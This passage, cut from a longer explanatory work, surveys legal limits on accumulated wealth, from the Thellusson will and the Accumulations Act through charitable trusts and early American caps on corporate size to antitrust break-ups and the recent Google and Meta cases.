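One well-known forecast put the final fund between £19 million and £38.4 million, and another put it at over £14 million. At 5% a year, £600,000 takes about seventy years to reach £19 million, which was a reasonable guess for how long the last of the nine people might survive. The family challenged the will, and their lawyer accused Thellusson of "posthumous avarice". In 1799 the Lord Chancellor called the plan "unkind and illiberal" but upheld it.

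The House of Lords agreed in 1805. Lord Eldon reasoned that all nine men were alive at Thellusson's death, so ownership of the fund would vest within the time the law allowed, and it did not matter that the nine received nothing. He also held that a donor could make income accumulate for as long as he could lawfully delay vesting, so the common law had no separate, shorter limit on accumulation.

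By then Parliament had already created one. The Accumulations Act of 1800, often called the Thellusson Act, allowed income to accumulate only during one of these periods:

- the donor's own life
- 21 years from the donor's death
- the childhood of anyone alive, or already conceived, when the donor died
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult

In *The Rule Against Accumulation*, a chapter of an old property textbook, Topham explains that one of the two rules limits how long a donor can stop land from being freely sold, and the other limits how long income can compound without anyone enjoying it. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. If it had, the accumulation would have ended by about 1818.

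Instead it ran until 1856, when the last of the nine, a grandson named Charles, died. After another lawsuit about who should inherit, two great-grandsons divided the property in 1859. One received an estate in Suffolk and the remaining Caribbean property. The other received Brodsworth and promptly replaced the old house there with a new one.

The whole fund came to less than £1 million. Even if we ignore the land Thellusson left, the £600,000 had grown by less than 0.9% a year. Sitkoff blames the trustees' fees, the cost of court supervision, and investment rules that pushed trustees towards mortgages and bonds. English Heritage suggests that the lawyers and trustees gained the most, and that the case may have helped inspire the long-running lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*.

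Patrick Polden, the historian on whom Sitkoff mostly relies, says that Thellusson went from a public menace to "a laughing stock". But the result reflects how this fund was managed more than how dangerous accumulation is. At 5%, the same £600,000 would have grown to more than £10 million by 1856. Parliament's Act did not cause the result either, because the accumulation it was meant to prevent ran its full course.

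Several American states copied the Act, and New York went further. In the twentieth century most of the states that still had such laws relaxed them to match the perpetuities period, and in 1941 a federal appeals court held that the common law allowed accumulation for the same period. The rules on perpetuities and accumulations can still lead to different results. In a 1999 Maine case, a will created a trust that was to last as long as the law allowed, with a quarter of the income reinvested every year. The court upheld the trust under a wait-and-see law, but it struck down the reinvestment clause from the beginning because it was not limited to 21 years, and gave that part of the property to the dead person's heirs.

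### Charities, Franklin and Holdeen

American law exempts charities from both rules. A charitable trust can last forever, and a donor can provide that the property goes to another charity if the first breaks a condition, even centuries later. Isabella Stewart Gardner's will, for example, gives her Boston museum's collection to Harvard if the museum significantly alters her arrangement of the art.

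The exemption applies only if the purpose is charitable. A Texan wanted trustees, including the US president, to accumulate money for 346 years and then give a million dollars to every American adult. In 2004 a court held that this was not a charitable purpose, so the perpetuities rule applied and the gift was void.

Benjamin Franklin used charitable status to set up two trusts that were to last 200 years. He created them in a codicil of June 1789, described in *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving*, and died the next year, leaving £1,000 each for the benefit of Boston and Philadelphia. Both funds were to grow for a century, pay out most of their money for public purposes, and then grow for another century. At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in the first hundred years.

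The two funds started with the same sum and the same instructions, but by 1990 Boston's held a little under $5 million and Philadelphia's less than half as much. Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest* attributes Boston's lead to smaller withdrawals during the second century. It reports that Philadelphia paid for scholarships, while Boston, after some litigation, gave its money to a technical college that the first payout had founded. These were useful gifts, but neither fund came close to dominating its city. The funds are also a limited test of perpetual accumulation, since Franklin ordered a large payout halfway through.

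Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was more ambitious. He thought governments should live on the income from endowments instead of taxes, and he set up trusts to prove it. A tax case, *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner*, concerned about fifty of these trusts, with terms of 500 or 1,000 years. One was to pay Hartwick College in New York State in 2936. In 1961 the *New York Times* warned that the compound interest on that gift could "shatter the nation's financial structure". *The magic of compound interest?* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that such a trust might be huge by the twenty-ninth century and still be small compared with the economy by then.

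Between 1945 and 1955 Holdeen also created five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, which he chose because he hoped its courts would be more sympathetic. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) describes the first. Each year the trustees paid a fraction of the income to the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body, and reinvested the rest. The fraction was the number of years since July 1944 divided by 500, so after ten years the association received 2%, and it would not receive half until 2194. In 2444 the state would receive everything. Holdeen had put in fairly modest sums, but by one estimate the five trusts had grown to more than $12 million.

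The court held that the accumulation was void. Charities were exempt from the fixed time limits, but a charity's accumulation still had to be reasonable given its purpose and circumstances. The court followed its 1964 decision in *James Estate*, in which it had rejected a 400-year accumulation as unnecessary and as serving no charitable purpose. A trust that accumulates almost all its income for centuries does almost no good in the meantime. According to an opinion in *James Estate*, the state's accumulation statute, read literally, could permit a fund of $10,000 to accumulate for 10,000 years. At 3% a year, the final sum would have 133 digits.

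Nobody in the Holdeen case defended the full 500 or 1,000 years of accumulation, and even the trustees wanted only to shorten it. The dispute was over the income that had already accumulated. Pennsylvania argued that the accumulation should count as valid until the court ruled against it, or at least until Holdeen died in 1967. The court disagreed, because a term of 500 years was either reasonable or unreasonable on the day Holdeen wrote it. His documents said that any income the trustees could not lawfully accumulate should go to the Unitarian Universalists, so the court gave them all of the income, past and future.

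The trusts survived with their capital intact, since no one had challenged their length, but under the reasonableness test the Holdeen funds had to pay out all their income. That test is vaguer than the limit in the 1800 Act. Franklin's plan ran for 200 years in two stages, and the *James* court refused to allow 400, but no decision sets a maximum number of years. The test also applies only if someone goes to court, and Holdeen's trusts had been accumulating for decades before anyone got a ruling.

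### Reasons for limiting the dead hand

The oldest justification for the rule against perpetuities is that land should be marketable. If the owner of a farm might lose it because of some event in the next century, few people will buy it, and the people who might inherit it could be impossible to find. The rule forces uncertain interests to vest or fail, so from time to time someone owns the whole farm and can sell it.

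This argument is much weaker today, because trustees can usually sell the land and keep the proceeds in trust for the same beneficiaries. Sitkoff makes a similar reply to the old fear that accumulating trusts would distort the economy by putting too much money into land. He points out that most wealth is now in financial assets and that modern law lets trustees choose a sensible mix of investments.

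A stronger argument is that long-lasting trusts are unfair to later generations. A donor cannot foresee what people will need long after his death, and those people have as good a claim to manage their own affairs as he had to manage his. Thomas Jefferson made a version of this argument in 1776 when he attacked entails in Virginia, saying that they cheated creditors, discouraged improvement and made children disobedient.

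Critics accept that old instructions can do harm but doubt that the rule is a good remedy. It can void a sensible gift to grandchildren when they turn 25 because of an event that nobody expects, while allowing a plan like Burt's to run for 92 years. Ireland's Law Reform Commission called it "rather a blunt instrument" and preferred to let courts vary troublesome trusts one at a time. Courts have long had some power to do this. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer forbade his trustees to sell the *New York World*, but in 1931 a New York court let them sell it anyway because the paper was losing so much money. However, beneficiaries have to pay for a case and persuade a judge, whereas a fixed deadline eventually gives them control without a court case.

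Fear of concentrated wealth was the main reason for the Accumulations Act. One concern was that a fund like Thellusson's would create subjects too powerful for the state to control. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge imagined an accumulating trust that might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". Many lawyers now think this fear was mistaken. The Law Reform Commission of Saskatchewan concluded that the social concerns behind the rules against perpetuities and accumulations no longer applied, and recommended abolishing both. Sitkoff repeats the law professor Jonathan Macey's argument that accumulation cannot concentrate wealth unless trustees consistently earn more than all other investors.

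Macey's argument leaves out spending, which Blanchet found to be the main drain on large private fortunes. A fund that earns only an average return but spends none of it can outgrow those fortunes without beating the market.

Sitkoff's practical objections are better. Trusts pay fees, and American income tax falls more heavily on income they retain. Beneficiaries who want money can press the trustees for it, and can go to court if the trustees abuse their discretion. In 2004 one Chicago trust company charged $28,500 a year on a trust of $3 million, or almost 1%, and $67,500 on one of $10 million, or under 0.7%, so its fees slowed the growth of larger trusts less.

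He would leave the distribution of wealth to income and estate taxes, which apply far more widely than an obscure property rule. Those taxes can affect the distribution only if they reach the property. Galle (2026), in *Taxing Dynasties*, estimates that American trusts with a permanent exemption from estate tax hold at least $4.5 trillion. That total covers a great many trusts and does not show that any one of them has become dominant, but it weakens the case for relying on the estate tax alone.

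### Corporations that own property outright

Neither rule applies to a corporation that simply owns its property, which leaves a large gap. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe the perpetuities rule as a limit on the time within which future interests must vest. If a man leaves a factory in trust for whichever of his descendants is alive in 200 years, the gift is void. If he gives the factory to a company, the company's ownership vests that day, so there is no future interest for the rule to limit, even if the company still owns the factory 200 years later.

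The rule against perpetuities depends on the kind of right, regardless of who holds it. It can apply to a corporation that holds an uncertain future right, since courts extended it to some options to buy property. The accumulation rule applies to instructions that a donor gives to trustees. When a company's directors reinvest profits year after year, they aren't following a donor's instructions, so the 1800 Act's periods never begin to run.

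A company's shares usually belong to people who will die, and the perpetuities rule applies if one of them tries to tie up the shares in a long trust. But the company keeps its own assets when its shares change hands.

The mortmain laws had covered this gap, at least for land, because they restricted the perpetual owner itself. In 1862 Parliament let ordinary business companies hold land without a licence, so they could keep it and reinvest the rent for as long as they existed.

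## Caps on the size, purpose and lifespan of American corporations, 1780s to 1930s

In the 1860s many American states still restricted business corporations much more tightly than Parliament did. The law that created a corporation stated what business it could do, and often limited how much capital it could raise, how much it could borrow and how many years it could exist. States had dropped most of the limits on size and lifespan by the early 1930s, and historians still disagree about whether competition between states was the cause.

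### One charter at a time

In the decades after independence, an American business could generally become a corporation only if a legislature passed a special act. Wright, in *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics*, counts more than 22,000 corporations formed this way between 1790 and 1860. He puts the total authorised capital of early corporations at about $4.5 billion, so the average company could raise only about $200,000.

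A charter usually tied a company to one project. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a bridge between Boston and Charlestown. The company could collect tolls for 40 years, after which the bridge would pass to the state. During that time it had to pay Harvard College £200 a year for lost ferry income. In 1792 the legislature extended the 40-year term to 70 years.

The U.S. Congress wrote much fuller limits into the 1791 act that created the Bank of the United States:

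- The charter ran for twenty years, until 4 March 1811.
- The bank could raise up to $10 million in capital, and all its property, including that capital, could not exceed $15 million.
- It could hold only the land it needed for its own premises, plus land that it took as security or in payment of debts.
- It could not owe more than $10 million beyond its deposits. If it did, the directors were personally liable for the excess, unless they had been absent or had dissented and promptly told the President.
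- It could not trade in ordinary goods. Anyone who took part in forbidden trading lost three times the value of the goods, and half of that went to the informer.

The charter also limited large shareholders' control by making votes rise more slowly than shares. A holder of two shares had one vote, a holder of 100 had 20, and a holder of 200 had 30, the most anyone could have.

The ceiling on total property limited how far the bank could grow by retaining profits, which a ceiling on share capital alone would not have done. If the bank had retained profits of 5% a year, its $10 million would have reached the $15 million ceiling in just over eight years. After that it would have had to pay out whatever it earned.

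Because its charter had a fixed term, the bank had to justify its renewal to Congress, which very narrowly refused in 1811. In 1816 Congress chartered a second bank with $35 million of capital, again for twenty years. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of that charter in 1832, but the bank obtained a new one from Pennsylvania and continued operating until it failed in 1841.

### Holding a corporation to its charter

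The main legal check on a corporation was the doctrine of ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"). A corporation had only the powers the law expressly gave it and those it needed for its main purpose. If a company chartered to make glass tried to buy a railway, a shareholder could ask a court to stop the purchase. Courts also often refused to enforce contracts that exceeded a company's powers.

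The doctrine also kept companies from combining, as Lamoreaux (2023) explains in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*. A corporation could buy another company's shares only if a statute allowed it, because buying shares did not count as a necessary power. A merger needed the consent of every shareholder, and a single objector could make it very expensive.

The state itself could bring a quo warranto ("by what authority") suit, in which the attorney general asked the court to make a corporation show its legal authority for what it was doing. If the corporation had none, the court could order it to stop or could revoke its charter. Such suits were relatively easy to win because the state had to prove only that the company had exceeded its charter, not that it had harmed competition. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the Chicago Gas Trust, holding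 that owning other companies' shares was not a lawful corporate purpose.

States also kept the power to change the terms of incorporation later. Marshall's decision in the Dartmouth case had treated a charter as a contract that the state could not alter on its own. Legislatures responded by writing a right to amend or revoke into new charters, and many state constitutions later extended that right to the general incorporation laws.

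Day-to-day supervision was weak. Lamoreaux found that some local officials only filed new charters in the county record books along with property deeds. Legislators assumed that the threat of dissolution would deter companies from misconduct, but judges hesitated to dissolve a large business. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court came close to dissolving Standard Oil of Ohio for joining the national oil trust. It ordered the company to leave the trust instead, and the company evaded the order.

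### From special favours to general laws

Special charters caused resentment because legislators gave them to political allies. *Legal change in an interest-group perspective* (1982) describes a market for corporate privileges in which each state's legislators were the only sellers. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2020) argues that governments could do little to regulate corporations as long as each one came from a political deal.

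The alternative was a general incorporation law, which let anyone form a corporation by filing a certificate and accepting standard terms. New York passed the first such law for manufacturing companies in 1811, capping their capital at $100,000 and their lifespan at twenty years. By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organised territories had a general law for manufacturing companies, according to *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017). According to Lamoreaux and Novak, most early general incorporation laws were "laden with regulatory restrictions", because people still feared that the rich would benefit most from the corporate form.

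General incorporation laws did little to limit companies while legislatures kept granting exceptions. Pennsylvania passed a general law for manufacturers in 1849, but fewer than a dozen companies used it in the first five years. In 1855 alone, according to Lamoreaux, the legislature passed 196 special bills creating business corporations or amending their charters. Like the English mortmain licence, the special charter exempted favoured owners from a limit that still applied to everyone else. By 1880, however, 24 of the 38 states had banned special charters in their constitutions.

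### Brandeis's account of the ceilings

The best-known history of these limits is a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). The case concerned a licence fee that Florida introduced in 1931, which rose with the number of shops an owner had. The owner of a single shop paid $5 a year, while the owner of 100 shops in several counties paid an average of $33.65 for each. The Court upheld most of the scheme but struck down the extra charge for chains that operated in more than one county. The majority said that corporations had as much right to the equal protection of the laws as human beings.

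Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed, arguing that doing business as a corporation was a privilege that a state could refuse or sell at any price. To show why voters might want to curb large corporations, he described how earlier generations had done so.

Brandeis wrote that legislatures kept denying charters to businesses long after they had begun granting them freely for religion, education and charity. He attributed this to fears that business corporations would threaten individual liberty and opportunity, create monopolies and subject workers to capital. Legislators also feared that corporations with perpetual life would absorb capital and bring "evils similar to those which attended mortmain". He believed this last fear explained why early laws limited corporations to 20, 30 or 50 years.

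His footnotes list the ceilings on capital state by state. The table gives some of the main ones.

| State | Ceiling on a company's capital | Year the ceiling ended |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 for manufacturers in 1811; $2 million for business corporations from 1875; $5 million from 1881 | 1890 |
| Massachusetts (manufacturing) | $200,000 from 1851; $500,000 from 1855; $1 million from 1871 | 1899 |
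| Pennsylvania | $500,000 from 1863; $1 million from 1874, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $1 million until 1907, then $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan (manufacturing) | $5 million from 1885; $25 million from 1903; $50 million from 1917 | 1921 |
| Missouri | $10 million until 1907, then $50 million | 1927 |

Under a Massachusetts law of 1870, a company formed to breed herring could have no more than $5,000. Until 1918, Maryland limited mining companies to $3 million and, in most of the state, to 500 acres. From 1911 to 1915, a Vermont judge could stop a company from having more than $10 million in capital if that would tend to create a monopoly.

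Brandeis overstated when he called ceilings on capital "long universal". Lamoreaux compared the early manufacturing laws of seven industrial states and found no maximum in New York's law of 1848 or in California's laws of the 1850s. New Jersey and Pennsylvania set a minimum in 1849 but no maximum. Limits on borrowing were more common. Six of the seven states had them, usually set at the amount of the company's capital. Hilt found similar variety elsewhere. Iowa's 1847 law had no ceiling on capital but limited a company's life to twenty years, while Connecticut's 1837 law set no limit on a company's life.

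The limits were also weaker than they look. When a company's term under a general law ran out, its shareholders could often vote to extend it, whereas the Bank of the United States had needed a new act of Congress. A ceiling on capital stock limited what a company could raise by selling shares, not what it could own. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had capital stock of only $2 million, far below Michigan's ceiling of $25 million, but it had built up a surplus of about $112 million from retained profits. When two shareholders sued, the Michigan Supreme Court made Ford pay a dividend of about $19 million but let it keep expanding. The Bank of the United States could not have grown this way, because its charter capped everything it owned.

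### New Jersey and its imitators

In 1890 New York's highest court ruled against a sugar refinery that had joined the national sugar trust. New York companies could not buy one another's shares, so the combined businesses needed a new legal form, which New Jersey already offered. In 1888 New Jersey had made mergers easier and begun to let corporations own shares in other corporations. In 1892 it expressly allowed companies to incorporate there and do all their business elsewhere. It made the power to hold shares unconditional in 1893 and passed a complete new corporation law in 1896.

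Allowing companies to own shares in other companies undermined limits on their size. Suppose the law limits each company to $1 million of capital. A company could spend its $1 million on just over half the shares in each of several other companies, and so control almost $2 million of capital. Each further layer of companies would nearly double that amount, while every company stayed within the limit.

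States had a financial reason to set generous limits on capital. Fees and annual taxes commonly depended on the amount of a company's stock, so a cap on capital also limited the state's income. A legal treatise of 1894, which Brandeis quotes, said that New Jersey paid for its government very largely out of revenue from New York enterprises. In the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations with a combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) concludes that the state helped large firms to rise by offering lenient law in return for fees and taxes.

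States competed for companies in what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. Delaware adopted a version of New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged less. State officials published pamphlets advertising their laws, and private firms made a business of arranging charters in the cheapest and most permissive states.

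New Jersey then tried to reverse course. Governor Woodrow Wilson said in 1911 that the state had granted charters far too freely, and in 1913 it passed a group of laws known as the Seven Sisters, which included a ban on companies holding one another's shares. Companies went elsewhere, and in 1917 a state commission called the lost revenue "perfectly legitimate" and recommended repeal. The legislature agreed. Delaware gained the most from the companies' departure. Of the 92 holding companies active on the New York Stock Exchange in 1928, 44 had Delaware charters. Delaware is still the legal home of most large American companies. A 2026 draft bill there would create a company managed by an AI agent.

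### A race to the bottom or useful competition

Brandeis argued that the large industrial states gave up their limits because local businesses could escape them by incorporating elsewhere, not because the states had decided the limits were wrong. When businesses incorporated elsewhere, the state was left with neither the revenue nor the control. He thought the consequences were grave and, drawing on research by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, reported that 200 companies outside banking controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth and that a few hundred people dominated those companies.

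Lamoreaux thinks this story exaggerates the race. By 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey's first move, only 13 states had made mergers easier and six let corporations hold shares in other corporations. At that point, 22 states still limited a company's life, 21 regulated its borrowing and seven capped its capital. Four of her seven industrial states took three or four decades to pass a comprehensive modern law. She also cites the legal scholar Roberta Romano's point that only a small state could earn enough from charters, relative to its budget, to make the competition worthwhile.

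A Supreme Court decision of 1869 allowed states to exclude out-of-state corporations from local business or admit them on conditions. In 1894 Massachusetts used this power to bar them from any kind of business that its own corporations could not do. By about 1900 all seven states had similar rules. But states could not use the power to interfere with interstate trade, and a state that shut out a large company might lose jobs.

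Lamoreaux favours the explanation that states were modernising their laws. Factories and their markets had grown enormously since the 1850s, and a ceiling that suited a cotton mill was too low for a steelworks. This probably explains some of the repeals, but the ceilings were still gone by 1933, when all seven states she studied had modern laws with no maximum on capital. Only New York's had limited a company's life. The rules those laws kept were mostly about voting, annual reports and directors' liability, which do not stop a company from growing.

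Some legal scholars go further and argue that the competition was good for business law. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies chartered there, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose a state with sound rules. Brandeis's own footnotes offer some support for this. Arizona and South Dakota offered cheap charters and attracted so many dubious companies that investors became wary of both states, and respectable businesses then avoided them. Permissive law also let firms combine and raise money on a scale that the old ceilings would have prevented. *Taxing Conditions*, a dissertation on states' fiscal interest in corporate law, describes how capitalists used New Jersey's rules to escape "ruinous competition". This benefited the firms, but their customers may have paid higher prices as a result.

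The two readings partly concern harm to different groups. Falling share prices can put pressure on a state whose laws hurt investors, but share prices do not reflect harm to workers, small competitors or voters, the people Brandeis had in mind. Competition between states may therefore have improved the rules that protect shareholders while removing those that protected everyone else from the size of corporations.

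### Limits on corporate farming

Limits on corporations' farmland lasted longer than limits on their capital. A company can avoid a state's cap on capital by reincorporating in Delaware, but any farmland it owns in Iowa remains subject to Iowa law.

Kansas restricted corporate farming in 1931. The next year North Dakota's voters banned it and gave corporations ten years to sell any farmland they did not need for their business. If a company missed the deadline, the county took the land, auctioned it and gave the company the proceeds. In 1945 the US Supreme Court upheld the law against a challenge by a Minnesota hospital corporation. The forced-sale rule resembled England's 1891 rule for land left to charity.

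Iowa, Minnesota, North Dakota and several nearby states still restrict corporate ownership of farmland, with exceptions for family companies. Iowa limits some types of farm corporation to 1,500 acres. Federal appeals courts struck down constitutional bans in South Dakota in 2003 and Nebraska in 2006 for discriminating against people from other states, although South Dakota still has an older statute. In North Dakota, about three-quarters of voters rejected an exception for dairy and pig farms in 2016, but in 2023 the legislature allowed outside investors into some livestock businesses, with a limit of 160 acres each.

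## Antitrust and the break-up of corporate groups, 1890 to 2026

A company could escape a state's cap on its size by taking a charter from another state. Federal antitrust law, which began in 1890, applies to a company regardless of which state chartered it. It restricts how firms combine and how a dominant firm may treat its rivals, but it sets no ceiling on what an owner may hold.

### From the oil trust to the holding company

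By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller and his partners controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining through companies in several states. Ohio law did not let their main company own shares in the others, so their lawyer adapted the trust. Under an agreement of 1882, the shareholders of about 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees in return for certificates that paid dividends from the whole group's profits. The trustees had the votes, so they chose every company's directors and could run the companies as one business, although each kept its own charter.

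Sugar refiners, whisky distillers and others copied the arrangement, and Congress responded with the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits every contract, "combination in the form of trust or otherwise", or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with other countries. Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolise any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Section 1 applies only when at least two parties act together, but a single firm can break section 2. The government can prosecute or ask a court for an order, and injured businesses can sue for three times their losses.

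At first the Act did little to stop large mergers. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the American Sugar Refining Company keep four Philadelphia refineries that brought its share of national capacity to about 98%, ruling that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. Two years later the Court ruled a price agreement among railways illegal. Competitors therefore had a reason to merge into one New Jersey holding company, which was apparently legal, instead of agreeing on prices, which was not. Standard Oil moved its own group into a New Jersey holding company in 1899.

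In 1904 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a holding company called Northern Securities violated the Sherman Act. The financier J. P. Morgan and the railway owner James J. Hill had used it to combine two competing railways, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, and the Court found that a common owner had no reason to let them compete. New Jersey had authorised the company to hold the shares, but Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a state charter could not excuse a breach of federal law. The Court upheld an order that stopped Northern Securities from voting its railway shares or receiving dividends on them.

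In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil. Chief Justice Edward White read the Sherman Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints of trade, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. He still ruled against the company, because its acquisitions and its treatment of rivals showed that it meant to drive others out of the business. The holding company had to distribute its shares in more than 30 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings.

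The break-up ended the group's common management without taking wealth from anyone. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the holding company, and afterwards he owned about a quarter of each piece. The pieces' share prices soon rose, so the break-up made him richer. The separation was not permanent either. Exxon and Mobil, which descend from two of the largest pieces, merged in 1999, and the two railways from the 1904 case merged in 1970 with the Supreme Court's approval.

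### Mergers, shared directors and the concentration index

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government stop a merger before it does harm. Section 7 prohibits an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. The original version covered only purchases of shares, so companies bought their rivals' factories instead, and Congress did not close that gap until 1950. Under a 1976 law, firms planning a large deal must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, share enforcement.

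Section 7 exempts shares that a buyer holds solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition. It also lets a company form subsidiaries to carry on its own lawful business.

Section 8 deals with control that does not depend on ownership. It bars a person from being a director or senior officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, unless the sales in which they compete are very small. Someone can still sit on the boards of an airline, a drug maker and a steel company, since these do not compete.

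To judge a merger between competitors, the agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Suppose five firms have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The index is 30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10², or 2,250. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined share is 25%, and the index rises to 30² + 25² + 20² + 25², or 2,550. The increase of 300 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 15 × 10).

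The current thresholds come from guidelines that the agencies issued in 2023 and kept when the administration changed in 2025. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. They would presume that the merger in the example is illegal. But the guidelines do not bind judges, and the firms could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that new competitors could easily enter the market.

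The result depends heavily on how the agencies define the market. If the same five firms supply only half of a wider market, the merging firms' shares are 7.5% and 5%, so the merger raises the index by only 75 points and the presumption no longer applies.

### Monopoly power and mere size

Courts take the test for monopolisation from *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). A firm violates section 2 of the Sherman Act if it has monopoly power in a relevant market and gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct. A firm that reached the same position through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" has done nothing illegal.

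Monopoly power means the power to control prices or exclude competition. Judges often infer it from a large market share that rivals cannot easily erode. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. Exclusionary conduct means harming rivals by means other than offering buyers a better deal, for example by using contracts that stop distributors from carrying a rival's product. If the government proves such harm, the firm can offer a legitimate business reason for its conduct. The government must then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

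In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law "does not make mere size an offence". The case concerned U.S. Steel, which J. P. Morgan formed in 1901 with a capitalisation of about $1.4 billion and around two-thirds of the country's steel output. Its chairman held dinners at which rival producers agreed to keep prices steady. The government sued in 1911, soon after the dinners stopped, and lost by four votes to three, with Brandeis and one other justice taking no part. The majority reasoned that a company that needed its rivals' help to fix prices could not have had the power to do it alone.

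Court-supervised break-ups have been rare since then. The Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974. AT&T settled in 1982 and split off its local telephone business into seven regional companies in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order a year later.

### Laws that limited structure directly

Twice in the twentieth century, Congress restricted the shape of corporate groups without requiring proof that they had harmed competition.

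The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 covered holding companies in the electricity and gas industries. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry. Some used layers of companies, each controlling the next, to control a great deal of property with little money. They could also charge their own power companies high fees, which customers paid through their bills. A state regulator had little power over a parent company in another state. Samuel Insull's group, based in Chicago, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

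Section 11 of the Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, to reduce each holding company to a single integrated system, which in practice meant connected utilities in one region and whatever other businesses they reasonably needed. A company could keep a second system only under narrow conditions, including that the second system could not operate independently without a substantial loss of cost savings.

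The section also generally allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. Suppose control requires just over half the shares at every level, and no company borrows. With two layers, an investor can control a utility with about one-eighth of its value, because the investor's stake halves at each of the three levels. With six layers, less than 1% is enough.

Utility companies called section 11 the "death sentence" and fought it in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1946. Among the losers was the North American Company, whose group of about 80 companies operated in 17 states. The SEC limited it to a system centred on St. Louis. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Section 11 changed the utility industry more thoroughly than the Sherman Act changed most of the industries it was applied to, although this took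 over twenty years.

Congress repealed the Act in 2005, effective February 2006. Supporters of repeal argued that state and federal regulators could now supervise utilities properly and that the ownership rules kept out investment. The Act had restricted the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway's control of the utility group MidAmerican Energy much more than its financial stake. Berkshire had owned more than 80% of the economic interest but less than 10% of the votes, because a larger voting stake would have brought it under the Act. It gained voting control as soon as the repeal took effect.

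The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which is still in force, generally bars a company that controls a bank from owning ordinary commercial businesses, although it may hold up to 5% of another company's voting shares. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, chooses a majority of the directors or is found by the Federal Reserve to have a controlling influence. The main concern was that a bank owned by a manufacturer might lend cheaply to its parent and refuse credit to the parent's competitors. Congress allowed banking groups into insurance and securities in 1999 but kept most of the barrier between banking and commerce. The best-known exception is the industrial loan company, a type of bank found mainly in Utah that a commercial firm may own. Walmart applied for one in 2005 and withdrew in 2007 after strong opposition.

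This Act restricts companies but not individuals, so one person may own both a bank and a factory. A trust counts as a company unless its terms require it to end within 25 years, or within 21 years and ten months after the death of people alive when it took effect. Congress used a version of the perpetuities period to decide which trusts to treat like corporations.

### When a group counts as one firm

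Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between separate parties, which raises the question of whether companies in the same group can conspire with each other. The Supreme Court answered this question in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. A former Regal executive then set up a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier. The supplier cancelled the order after Copperweld sent it a warning letter. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired.

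The Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It reasoned that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", so an agreement between them is no different from a decision inside a single company. Otherwise a company that ran its tubing business as a subsidiary would face liability that it could have avoided by running it as a department. Three justices dissented, arguing that such a group could restrain trade as effectively as two independent companies.

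Under this rule, a parent with a thousand wholly owned subsidiaries can set all their prices and divide customers among them without breaking section 1. The government can still challenge the acquisitions that built the group, or bring a section 2 case if the group monopolises a market or comes dangerously close to doing so. The Court did not decide whether the rule covers partly owned subsidiaries. In 2010 it held that the 32 teams of the National Football League could conspire under section 1 when they licensed their trademarks together, because each team was a separate centre of decision-making. That test may be hard to apply to copies of one AI system.

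### The Google and Meta cases

Three lawsuits against large technology companies show how quickly these rules work today.

| Case | Government sued | Ruling on liability | Remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024: illegal monopolies in search and search text advertising | September 2025: conduct rules, no sale of the Chrome browser | Both sides have appealed |
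| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: illegal monopolies and tying | September 2026: conduct rules, no sale of the ad exchange | Google is appealing |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: no current monopoly | None | The FTC has appealed |

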